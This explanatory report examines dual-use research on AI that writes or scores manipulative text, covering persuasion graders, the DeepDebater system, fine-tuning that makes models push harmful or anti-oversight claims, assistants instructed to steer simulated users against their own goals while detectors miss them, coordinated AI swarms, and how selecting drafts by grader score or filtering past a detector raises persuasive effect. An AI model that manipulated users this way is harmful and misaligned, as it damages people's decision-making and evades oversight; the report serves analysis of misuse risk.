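# Dual-use risks of AI that writes or grades manipulative text, and the argument that the capability is not new

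## What makes research on manipulative text dual-use?

Research on manipulative text covers AI systems that write messages meant to change what people believe or do, and systems that measure how manipulative such messages are. Most of the researchers who build these systems want to understand or prevent manipulation. The work is dual-use because others can use the same systems to manipulate people.

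Suppose a laboratory trains a model to score messages for manipulation, from 0 for a plain statement of fact to 100 for an outright scam. It uses the model to block any chatbot reply that scores above 60, and publishes the model so that others can do the same. A fraudster downloads it, has another chatbot write fifty versions of a message to an elderly target, and sends the one that scores highest. The fraudster has used the unaltered model to select the kind of message the laboratory uses it to block.

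The case is invented, but its parts exist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists classifiers that detect manipulation among the safeguards AI developers could adopt. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent built a related scoring model in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024). They collected 2,697 pairs of short texts, each an original and an AI rewrite, and asked three people per pair which text used more persuasive language and by how much. A model trained on the answers scores new pairs from −3 to 3. Its scores track the human ones closely (a rank correlation of 0.845, against 0.388 for a guess based on text length alone). Pauli and colleagues hoped the tool would help reduce unwanted persuasive language, but their ethics statement concedes that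 people could use the same measurements maliciously.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. A generator is a language model, or a larger system built around one, that writes persuasive or manipulative text, and a grader is a model that scores such text. Some graders are classifiers, which sort text into categories. Others are language-model judges, which are general-purpose models given written scoring instructions. A reward model is a grader that predicts some wanted outcome, and developers use it to select another model's outputs or to train that model. This training usually happens in post-training, the stage after initial training on text, when developers shape the model's behaviour. Whoever runs post-training decides whether to penalise or reward high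 manipulation scores.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish it from coercion, which uses threats or other incentives too strong to resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", which the listener can inspect and reject. Some writers use "persuasion" only in this narrow sense. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

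Tailoring a message to its reader does not by itself make it manipulative. Telling a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster than the car is rational persuasion if it is true, whereas picking out an anxious person and exaggerating a danger to them is manipulation. On this account, manipulation harms how a person decides, even if nothing bad follows. Honest persuasion does not, but it can still end badly. For example, good arguments might convince a carer to cook a nutritious meal for a child when neither the carer nor the person persuading them knows the child is allergic to an ingredient.

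El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls the distinction contentious, since researchers disagree about how to draw it.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. Many definitions require it to be covert, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes it as often hidden from the target. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do friends who press someone to smoke, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Other definitions say that manipulation bypasses reason. A strict reading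 of this excludes guilt trips, which the victim may think about at length, while a loose reading includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would condemn. A third proposal treats manipulation as trickery, which covers lies and gaslighting but not emotional blackmail. Defining it as pressure has roughly the opposite problem. Several philosophers define it as either trickery or pressure, but this leaves it unclear why the two should count as one phenomenon. There are also borderline cases that no definition has resolved to general satisfaction, such as the surgeon who says "90% survive" rather than "10% die" because patients then agree more readily.

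Anyone who builds a grader has to settle these disputes, even if only by stipulating a definition. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, chose eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, and had a language-model judge look for them. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in longer conversations, has fifteen strategies with a rule for recognising each. Pauli and colleagues measured persuasive style whether or not the underlying argument was sound, without drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation.

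Grading text by how manipulative it looks limits what a misuser gains, because a message can look manipulative and persuade nobody. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as turning a participant against a policy, and in one condition also told it to use manipulative cues. In the conversations on public policy, cues appeared in 30.3% of replies with that instruction and in 8.8% without it, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, though this may have other causes. So the fraudster in the opening case, who sends whichever message scores highest, might well send an unpersuasive one. A grader trained on what people did after reading would be more useful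 to the fraudster.

### What counts as dual use

In export law, "dual use" refers to goods with both civilian and military applications. That definition fits little of what language researchers do, so in *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people in the field to write a better one and a checklist for authors. Their first draft covered any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Although 56% of respondents agreed with it, most found it too vague. The revised definition is the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent", where artefacts include code, data and models.

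The definition requires that the maker meant no harm and that a later user does. The laboratory and the fraudster fit it. A translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes does not, nor does a health chatbot that frightens patients away from treatment because of a fault in its training, since nobody set out to do harm with either. The definition also excludes technology whose main use is harmful from the start, such as a scam-writing system that a criminal group builds for its own scams.

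In a dual-use case, a person chooses to cause harm, so a model that manipulates people on its own initiative is a separate danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use separately from scenarios in which AI systems manipulate people to escape oversight, though it notes that much of the evidence applies to both. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation by the model itself and explicitly excluded its use as a tool for other people's influence campaigns, but their judge could be used to study either.

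*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) reported a survey of people who build text-writing systems, in which one respondent called the question of dual use "ridiculous" and asked about the potential negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. A definition broad enough to include hammers would be useless, but language researchers do not regard all their work as equally open to abuse. Kaffee and colleagues asked researchers to rate the tasks they worked on from 1 to 5 for vulnerability to misuse. Text generation averaged 3.8 and information extraction 2.8, and deliberate manipulation was among the harms respondents named most often. Although 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, only 46% thought about it often or always, and nearly a third took no steps against misuse.

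Misusing research may also take less expertise than it once did. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models could turn harmless published research from a range of fields into technically plausible proposals for doing harm. The proposals were untested, and the language models that assessed them differed systematically in their judgments, so we can infer little about how many would work.

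### Why researchers build these systems

The most obvious reason to study manipulative text is to detect it. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) presents a method for detecting mental manipulation in conversations among several people, which might help victims or moderators. Even a detector that nobody turns into a writing aid can be dangerous, and *SELF-PERCEPT* lists risks such as reading private conversations without consent or branding a political opponent a manipulator. Another reason is safety testing. To find out whether its chatbot will manipulate users, a company has to provoke the behaviour and then measure it, as Akbulut and colleagues did, and this requires both a generator and a grader.

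Social scientists want to know why machine-written arguments work. *I understand your perspective* (2026), which studies persuasion by language models through a theory of communication, warns that developers could use its findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups for harmful purposes. The explanation itself creates this risk, even if the researchers build no new system. Health campaigns and debate are other reasons to study persuasion. Pauli and colleagues review earlier experiments with AI-written messages in favour of vaccination, and others in which a model argues against a person one to one.

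In counter-propaganda research, the text generator is the goal. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) wanted to answer pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. They had a language model write 390 replies to three such claims, covering every combination of thirteen rhetorical techniques and ten styles for each claim, and five students compared the replies in pairs. They used the best combinations in a second system, where one model writes a reply, eighteen others imitate real pro-Russian users of the social network X and score it from 0 to 100, and another uses their comments to rewrite the first model's instructions, for up to 25 rounds. Two human judges preferred the refined replies to the unrefined ones more than 80% of the time.

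Kronfeld and colleagues say that nothing in this design depends on the direction of the message. It takes a target message, a simulated audience and something to maximise, so in principle it would also serve a propagandist. Their results also show how hard it is to avoid manipulation. They describe their framework as excluding deceptive or coercive tactics. Yet fear mongering, which El-Sayed and colleagues classify as manipulation, did best at stirring emotion, and card stacking, the selective use of favourable facts, did best at getting replies shared. A good cause may excuse some of this, but anyone who reuses the system gets the same techniques, whatever their purpose.

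### From biology to text

Much of the debate about dual use developed around nuclear physics and the life sciences. In 2001 Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile, as a form of pest control. The new strain instead killed every mouse it infected, including vaccinated ones, which raised the worry that someone would apply the technique to smallpox.

The argument for calling text generators dual-use comes from bioethics, and it starts from the view that the moral importance of a misuse depends on how much harm it could do, whether or not a germ or a chemical is involved. Writing fake news by hand takes time and money, and a generator removes the need for most of both. It can also flood a site with comments that seem to come from many independent citizens, which is known as astroturfing. If people can no longer tell what is true, they lose some of their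 ability to run their own lives and to vote sensibly, and on this argument that is enough harm to make the generators dual-use. A 2019 experiment gave early support to this concern. Between 58% and 72% of readers found news articles by GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, credible, compared with 83% for a real *New York Times* article. This definition of dual use is somewhat wider than the one in *Thorny Roses* because it includes culpable carelessness, such as filling the web with unreliable machine-written advice.

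The comparison with biology is limited because persuasion is legal and common, and so is much manipulation. Advertisers, politicians, charities and parents all do it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes manipulative tactics as commonplace. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A government can list dangerous pathogens and restrict who may handle them, but it could hardly do the same for frightening sentences, since the same sentence may be a fair warning from a doctor and a lie from a seller of fake cures. Incentives for misuse are also common. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2025) observes that people have a strong incentive to move from rational persuasion to manipulation wherever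 effective influence brings rewards.

Many researchers who publish such systems reply that the capability is not new, since people have always written manipulative text and anyone can now get it from an existing model. They conclude that their work adds little risk beyond what already exists. Kronfeld and colleagues say the added risk lies "more in convenience than in new capability".

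## How can a system that writes persuasive text be turned to harm?

How useful a text generator is to a propagandist depends on which parts of the work it does. A generator usually works in stages, from a goal to a delivered message, and some stages are easier to redirect than others. An AI system built for American student debates is a useful example because it has all of these stages.

### The parts of a debating system

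In policy debate, a competition for US high-school and college students, one team proposes a plan to carry out a set resolution, and the other team argues against it. Debaters build their cases from "cards", which are quotations from published sources, each with a full citation and a short claim that the quotation is supposed to support.

In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) present DeepDebater, which produces both sides of an entire debate on a topic the user types in. Its language-model agents have separate roles and use tools such as a search engine. One group drafts a plan. Others look for evidence that a problem exists, that nobody is solving it and that the plan would. They search a database of more than three million cards, often going through hundreds for one argument, and a reviewing agent sends drafts back for revision. Agents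 for the opposing team then receive the finished case and write the attack on it. For every later speech, the agents receive the full transcript so far, so they can answer the previous speech. Finally, a speech synthesiser reads out the text and an animation program adds a talking face.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model by 2025 standards. A full debate cost $1–3 as text, $3–5 with sound and $20–50 with video. Roush and colleagues published the code.

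Roush and colleagues tested the system in two ways. Five experienced debate coaches rated three of its arguments and three human-written ones on the same topic, without knowing which were which. They gave the system 4.32 out of 5 for quality and the humans 3.65. In 20 simulated debates against human-written opening speeches, one AI judge declared the system the winner 85% of the time, and a second, reading the same transcripts, 80%. Neither test measured whether a speech changed anyone's mind, so the "superpersuasive" in the paper's title is unproven. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that arguments expert judges like may not persuade ordinary people.

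Honest material most easily becomes misleading when a system selects evidence. In the sample debate that Roush and colleagues published, on whether the US, Canada and Mexico should form a union like the European one, the agents found a commentary on organised crime around the world in which a security researcher calls for international cooperation. They wrote a speech around it claiming that this evidence "directly proves the necessity" of a North American Union. The quotation is genuine, and a listener who does not look it up could easily think the expert reached that conclusion. Roush and colleagues warn about claims that are "factually referenced but misleading", and note that competitive debate does not necessarily reward the truth.

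To use such a system for propaganda, someone would have to adapt each part, and would still lack things that no text generator supplies.

| Part | What a bad actor would have to change | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the topic, which the user chooses anyway | A clear idea of whose opinion matters |
| Plan | The debate format, which few people outside the contest would sit through | Knowledge of what the target audience cares about |
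| Evidence selection | The card collection, which ends in 2022 and centres on the US | Sources that the audience trusts |
| Drafting | The style, which suits specialist judges | Evidence that the text works on ordinary readers |
| Rebuttal | The opponent, from a debating team to members of the public | Accounts to reply from, and people who will engage with them |
| Delivery | The outlet, from a demonstration to a real platform | An audience, and the money to produce video in bulk |

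The changes in the middle column are mostly routine software work. The items in the last column are harder to get, but some misuses need them more than others. Roush and colleagues list five risks. First, someone could combine the system with personal profiles and tests of competing versions to aim arguments at each person's biases, which requires data about the targets and a way to observe their reactions. Second, someone could flood online forums with well-referenced posts to fake a consensus, which requires many accounts. The third risk, fraud and harassment, requires much less, since a scammer only has to reach one person who believes the story. Fourth, sustained persuasion could undermine the informed consent of children or people with diminished capacity. Fifth, a system built to win may pick up manipulative shortcuts that nobody asked for, which is a fault in the system rather than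 a misuse.

### Training a model to persuade

A bad actor could also alter the model that writes the text. The usual method is fine-tuning, a form of post-training that uses a fairly small set of examples. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) examined whether a developer might accidentally create a harmful persuader this way. They took a collection of 1,294 arguments about 56 uncontroversial claims, removed the 280 that were deceptive by design, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on the rest.

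They then tested it on 600 claims in six categories. In each test, a simulated user began by doubting the claim, and a language-model judge decided whether the model tried to change the user's mind. The model had no instruction to persuade. On plainly harmful claims, such as that one should kidnap and torture a person's relative, the model tried to persuade the user in 4% of conversations, up from 0%.

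This 4-percentage-point effect is very small, about four claims if the six categories are equal in size. Chang and colleagues tested one small model and one set of persuasion data, and they report no measure of variation, so a second training run might not reproduce the effect. The rise for conspiracy theories, from 23% to 59%, is less likely to be noise. Attempts rose from 25% to 33% for claims that would undermine human control, such as that AI should be free of legal limits, but barely changed for controversial claims (78% to 77%). All these figures count attempts, whether or not they would have convinced anybody, and no human checked the judge's decisions.

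Chang and colleagues also trained the model on the answers of a stereotypically evil assistant, and its persuasion attempts on the plainly harmful claims rose from 0% to 82%. This result matters more for deliberate misuse, because anyone who wants a harmful persuader can train one directly and has little reason to rely on spillover from harmless data. They may not need to train anything, since earlier research that the paper builds on found that many models often attempt harmful persuasion when simply told to. The spillover is mainly a problem for well-meaning companies, which might fine-tune a shopping assistant or companion chatbot and get a pushier model than they intended.

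### The 2023 forecast

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway a target audience's opinions. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) assesses how language models would affect such operations, a task it calls "inherently speculative". The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown, and draws on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts.

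Their forecast covers actors, behaviour and content. Cheaper text would tempt more people to run operations, and would give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda as a service. Operations would grow in scale, and expensive tactics, such as testing messages on one platform before using them on another, would become cheaper. New tactics would appear, including chatbots that argue with people one to one. Messages would become more convincing, especially where the propagandist does not know the audience's language or culture well. They would also be harder to detect, because propagandists would have less need to copy text, and investigators often find fake accounts through copied text. For instance, an editor at an outlet that had received work from the invented journalists of one Russian military-intelligence site noticed that they were plagiarising each other.

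Goldstein and colleagues support the prediction about cost with a simple calculation. Suppose an operator earns *w* per hour and can either write *h* posts or check *r* machine-written posts in that time. Generating a post costs *c*, and a share *p* of generated posts are good enough to use. A usable post then costs *w*/*h* by hand and (*c* + *w*/*r*)/*p* with the model. If the model already exists, *c* is close to zero, and the model is cheaper whenever *r*/*h* > 1/*p*. For example, if one generated post in five is usable, the model is cheaper when the operator can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and this condition is now easy to meet.

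The calculation covers only writing. Goldstein and colleagues themselves say a propagandist needs a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience open to influence. Publishing an open generator provides the first two. Distribution is sometimes easy too, because some institutions invite text from anyone. In 2019 a student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. In a later experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no difference on others. Reaching people on social media is much harder.

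Some of the forecast's technical doubts have since been resolved. In 2022 even the best models tended to lose coherence over long passages and could write only about 1,500 words at a time, but DeepDebater produces eight linked speeches with a cheap model. Only real campaigns can test the predictions about who would run operations and how well they would work.

### Malicious assistants

A chatbot that people already use for advice has an audience and probably some of its trust. In the hackathon project *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) studied how such an assistant might abuse its position. They instructed some assistants to steer users towards decisions that went against the users' own goals. The users were also language models, each with a short personality description, and they faced eight kinds of decision, from what to have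 for lunch to whether to report unethical behaviour at work.

The assistant was much more persuasive when it planned ahead. When it had no plan, simulated users finally accepted its advice in 2% of cases after one recommendation and in 6% after a second attempt. When it first wrote a plan, acceptance rose to 15% and 36%. Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user openly, and the user often rejected them. Those with a plan were more likely to agree with the user at first and then slowly reframe the decision.

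Pi and colleagues also tried to detect the malicious assistants with another language model. It missed 73% of them when it gave a yes-or-no verdict, but only 20% when it scored each conversation from 0 to 10 and flagged those above a low threshold. Scoring also raised the number of false alarms from 15 to 129, in roughly 6,500 conversations with harmless assistants. Nearly half of the 129 false alarms came from the scenario about reporting misconduct.

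These experiments show that a model can follow an instruction to manipulate and that a detector can miss the manipulation, but they do not measure how many people would give in. Pi and colleagues used simulated users because exposing real people to harmful manipulation would be unethical, but they say that such users do not fully capture human thinking, decisions or emotions.

Direct comparisons with people support this caution. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares how people's beliefs changed after they read social media comments with how models simulating each person responded. The models changed their beliefs more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people found convincing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that ordinary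 language models playing the target can be "overly responsive to naive persuasion". So the 36% might be far from the human figure, in either direction. The same problem affects the simulated X users that Kronfeld and colleagues used to refine their counter-propaganda. More realistic simulated users would make such tests more informative, but would also give manipulators better targets to practise on.

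### Coordination between agents

The systems described so far produce a speech or a conversation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the new element is coordination. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. Their definition also requires that the agents adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could post in bulk, but they relied on rigid scripts or many paid staff.

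Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm can exploit the way people use other people's opinions as evidence. Agreement among many strangers is informative if each has thought about the question separately. A swarm can imitate this with accounts that differ in voice, interests and posting times but are all run by one operator. Readers then give the apparent consensus more weight than it deserves, and may pass it on. The swarm can also test many versions of a message and spread whichever gets the best response, which automates the kind of selection that a grader makes possible. The paper presents these harms as conditional on how platforms rank posts and check identities.

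Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of how slow and costly human-run operations are, and expect AI to remove those limits. But the figures are equally consistent with most people never seeing propaganda or not caring about it, and better coordination may not change that.

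Some evidence suggests that AI agents sway people more when the agents agree with one another. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. On questions of value, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Some participants suspected that the agents were coordinating and held to their original view more firmly. A unanimous group also gave more opposing arguments than a group with one dissenter, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of agreement from that of hearing more arguments.

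Agents seem able to coordinate with little help. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 40 ordinary users and 10 campaign agents told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. All of them were language models. In one setting the campaign agents knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on strategy. Knowing their teammates produced almost as much coordination as the meetings did. The share of the campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts was 82% when they knew only the goal, 96% when they also knew their teammates, and 94% when they held meetings.

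The campaign benefited modestly. Re-shares by ordinary users rose from 0.75 per post when agents knew only the goal to 1.02 when they knew their teammates and 1.19 when they held meetings, but comments stayed level and the audience became no more diverse. The campaign agents' posts were also much more alike than ordinary users' posts, with an average similarity of about 0.9 compared with 0.6, and the similarity rose slightly as coordination increased. This counts against the swarm argument, which assumes that agents can coordinate and still look independent. Agents told to vary their style might do better, but Orlando and colleagues did not test this.

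In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), several of whom also made the swarm argument, simulated whole campaigns. Their software treats writing a post, making it visible, having a simulated citizen encounter it and changing that citizen's opinion as separate steps, and a post has no effect until a citizen encounters it. In the main experiments, 1,000 campaign agents targeted 10,000 citizens, whose opinions moved in the intended direction on all three topics, including trust in Russia and trust in public institutions. The size of the shift depends on rules the researchers chose, so it means little outside the software, and they state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

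Both simulations also supply the campaign with ready-made accounts. Olejnik and colleagues allowed one campaign agent for every ten citizens, and about half the citizens interacted with at least one. Orlando and colleagues allowed one for every four ordinary users. To match these ratios on a real platform in a city of a million people, an operator would need between 100,000 and 250,000 convincing accounts, and would have to keep the platform from removing them.

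## How can a tool that grades manipulative text be used to produce it?

A grader writes nothing itself, but someone who also has a text generator can use the grader's scores to choose between the generator's drafts or to train it. They can use the scores to make the text less manipulative or more manipulative, and switching from one to the other may only require changing a minus sign in the code. Publishing a grader can therefore help people produce manipulative text, even though it may seem safer than publishing a generator.

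### Reversing a score

The best-known reversal comes from drug discovery. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe software that a small American company used to design medicines. It proposed molecules and scored them with models that predicted their toxicity and their activity against a biological target. The company normally rewarded activity and penalised toxicity, to protect patients. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its researchers rewarded both and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including VX and several other known chemical weapons. The researchers synthesised none of them, so the toxicity of the new ones remains a prediction.

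Researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly, using a reward model that had learned from people's ratings, when a coding error flipped the sign of the reward (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The model was now rewarded for text that people would rate poorly. Flipping the reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same error also affected a penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary English, and the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

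A manipulator can also use a published detector without reversing its score, by running drafts through it and sending only those it does not flag.

### What the score measures

Unlike a high toxicity score, which predicts harm to the body, a high manipulation score may not predict any effect on a reader. How much someone gains by misusing the grader depends on what it learned to predict.

Pauli and colleagues built a model that grades style. They defined persuasion as an attempt to influence someone, successful or not, and did not measure whether any reader's opinion changed. Someone who misuses the model by picking the highest-scoring draft gets the one that sounds most persuasive.

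A language-model judge scores text on whatever its written instructions describe, as the model understands them. It is inexpensive because it needs no training data, but its persuasiveness score is a guess about how readers will respond. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgments, though current models may judge better.

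Researchers can also record people's opinions before and after a conversation and train a grader to predict the change. The grader learns from real effects, but it is expensive to train because every training conversation needs a person.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

A simple formula shows how these differences affect best-of-*k* selection, in which a generator writes *k* drafts and a grader picks one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, a measure of how much they differ in persuasive power. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's scores and those effects, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. If scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a draft that scores *z* standard deviations above average has an expected effect ρσ*z* above average. Sending the top-scoring draft therefore gains, compared with sending one at random:

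expected gain ≈ ρ × σ × E[max of *k* normal draws]

The last term is the average value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The right-hand column below gives the gain for an invented case in which the grader is mediocre (ρ = 0.3) and the drafts' effects have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (pp) on a 0–100 opinion scale.

| Drafts (*k*) | E[max] | Expected gain if ρ = 0.3 and σ = 4 pp |
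|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 pp |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.2 pp |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.0 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.2 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.0 pp |

Even a mediocre grader is useful when drafts are easy to produce, although the returns diminish quickly. Going from 20 drafts to 100 increases the gain by about a third. The formula also shows that selection gains little if the drafts are about equally persuasive (σ is small), and does no better than picking at random if the grader's scores are unrelated to real effects (ρ is zero).

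This is an idealisation, because real drafts from one model resemble each other and may not follow a normal distribution. A correlation measured on ordinary drafts may also not hold among the highest-scoring ones, because generating more drafts makes it more likely that the top-scoring draft is one the grader overrates.

Pauli and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.845 between the model's scores and people's ratings of language. The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the model's scores and changes of opinion, which nobody has measured and which could be close to zero. Akbulut and colleagues found that instructing Gemini to use manipulative cues did not make it significantly more persuasive on public policy, which suggests that a grader of manipulative style would have a low ρ, at least on political topics.

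### A grader trained on changes of opinion

The largest test of selection by predicted effect is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study with three experiments. In the study, 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political positions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public spaces. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns (nine minutes on average), and rated it again. A model's effect is the difference between its participants' final ratings and those of a control group, most of whom chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as cats or dogs.

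The version in *Science* lists 76,977 participants. This figure counts people once for each experiment they took part in, and the methods section gives the number of different individuals as 42,357.

To build the grader, Hackenburg and colleagues cut 56,283 conversations from the first experiment into partial transcripts, ending after one turn, two turns and so on. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict, from each partial transcript, how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end of the conversation. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply and ratings of the conversation, which helped prevent it from merely memorising the training data. In the later experiments, a generator wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, the grader scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

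Selecting text with the grader increased the persuasive effect of two open-weight Llama models by 2.32 percentage points (pp), from a baseline of 7.3 pp. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that its effect rose from about 6 to 9 pp, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less. Selection had almost no effect on them in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third, for a precision-weighted average gain of 0.63 pp.

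The formula helps explain this difference. If we crudely treat a whole conversation as a single choice, a gain of 2.32 pp from 12 drafts implies that ρσ was about 1.4 pp for the Llama models, and a gain of 0.80 pp from 20 drafts implies about 0.4 pp for the commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which means that σ is smaller and the grader has less to choose between.

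The researchers also tried to make the Llama models imitate successful persuasion by fine-tuning them on about 9,000 conversations that had changed minds more than expected given the topic and the person. This added 0.26 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using the grader to choose between drafts did work, so the grader was the valuable part of the system.

Making a small model as persuasive as a large proprietary one was harder than the University of Oxford's news release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) suggests. In it, the study's lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, said that very small, widely available models "can be fine-tuned" to match massive proprietary ones. Fine-tuning the small model for persuasion had no measurable effect. The gain came from using a version of GPT-4o, a large proprietary model, to score a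 dozen drafts at every turn. Someone who copied the method exactly would depend on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could close their account. They could instead train a strong open-weight model to grade the drafts, but they would still need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been recorded.

The starting point of 6 pp is also lower than it might have been. To compare models fairly, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each raw model the same light training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so they did not use Meta's own chat version of Llama. For Qwen1.5-72B, another open-weight model, they tested both kinds, and the developer's chat version moved opinions by 8.7 pp, compared with 6.3 pp for theirs. So someone misusing a model could gain about as much by downloading the developer's version as the Llama models gained from the grader. It is unclear whether the grader would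 add much on top of that, but the results for commercial models suggest it would not.

On the other hand, the experiment may understate what a grader can do. Each participant's model had instructions to use one persuasive strategy, so the grader chose only among replies that used that strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues think a grader free to choose among strategies would probably do better.

The researchers published their aggregated data, their analysis code and the full wording of their persuasion prompts, but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Their availability statement does not list the trained grader, and someone would need the withheld conversations to rebuild it.

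### The other levers

The same experiments show how the grader compares with other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Additional effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Grader chooses replies, Llama models | +2.32 pp |
| Grader chooses replies, commercial models | +0.63 pp |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.59 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp |
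| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 pp |
| Information about the person | +0.43 pp |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 pp |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 pp |

One of the largest gains came from OpenAI's own post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, yet the later one was ahead by more than the 3.19 percentage points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI has not explained what it changed. Anyone who used the newest commercial model therefore got a bigger improvement than Llama got from the grader, without any work of their own.

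The prompt was also free. It tells the model to lead with facts the person is unlikely to know, cite studies and build a logical case. It did better than seven alternatives, including storytelling, appeals to what other people think, and a prompt that described all the strategies and let the model mix them. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the person's own values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens first and argues later. A misuser can copy the prompt from the paper's supplement and gain about as much as the Llama models gained from the grader. They can also combine the prompt with the grader, because the grader chose between replies to the same prompt.

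Personalisation mattered less than many people fear. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, and none added more than 1 percentage point. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned the model on conversations that included personal details such as age and party, and gave those details to the grader.

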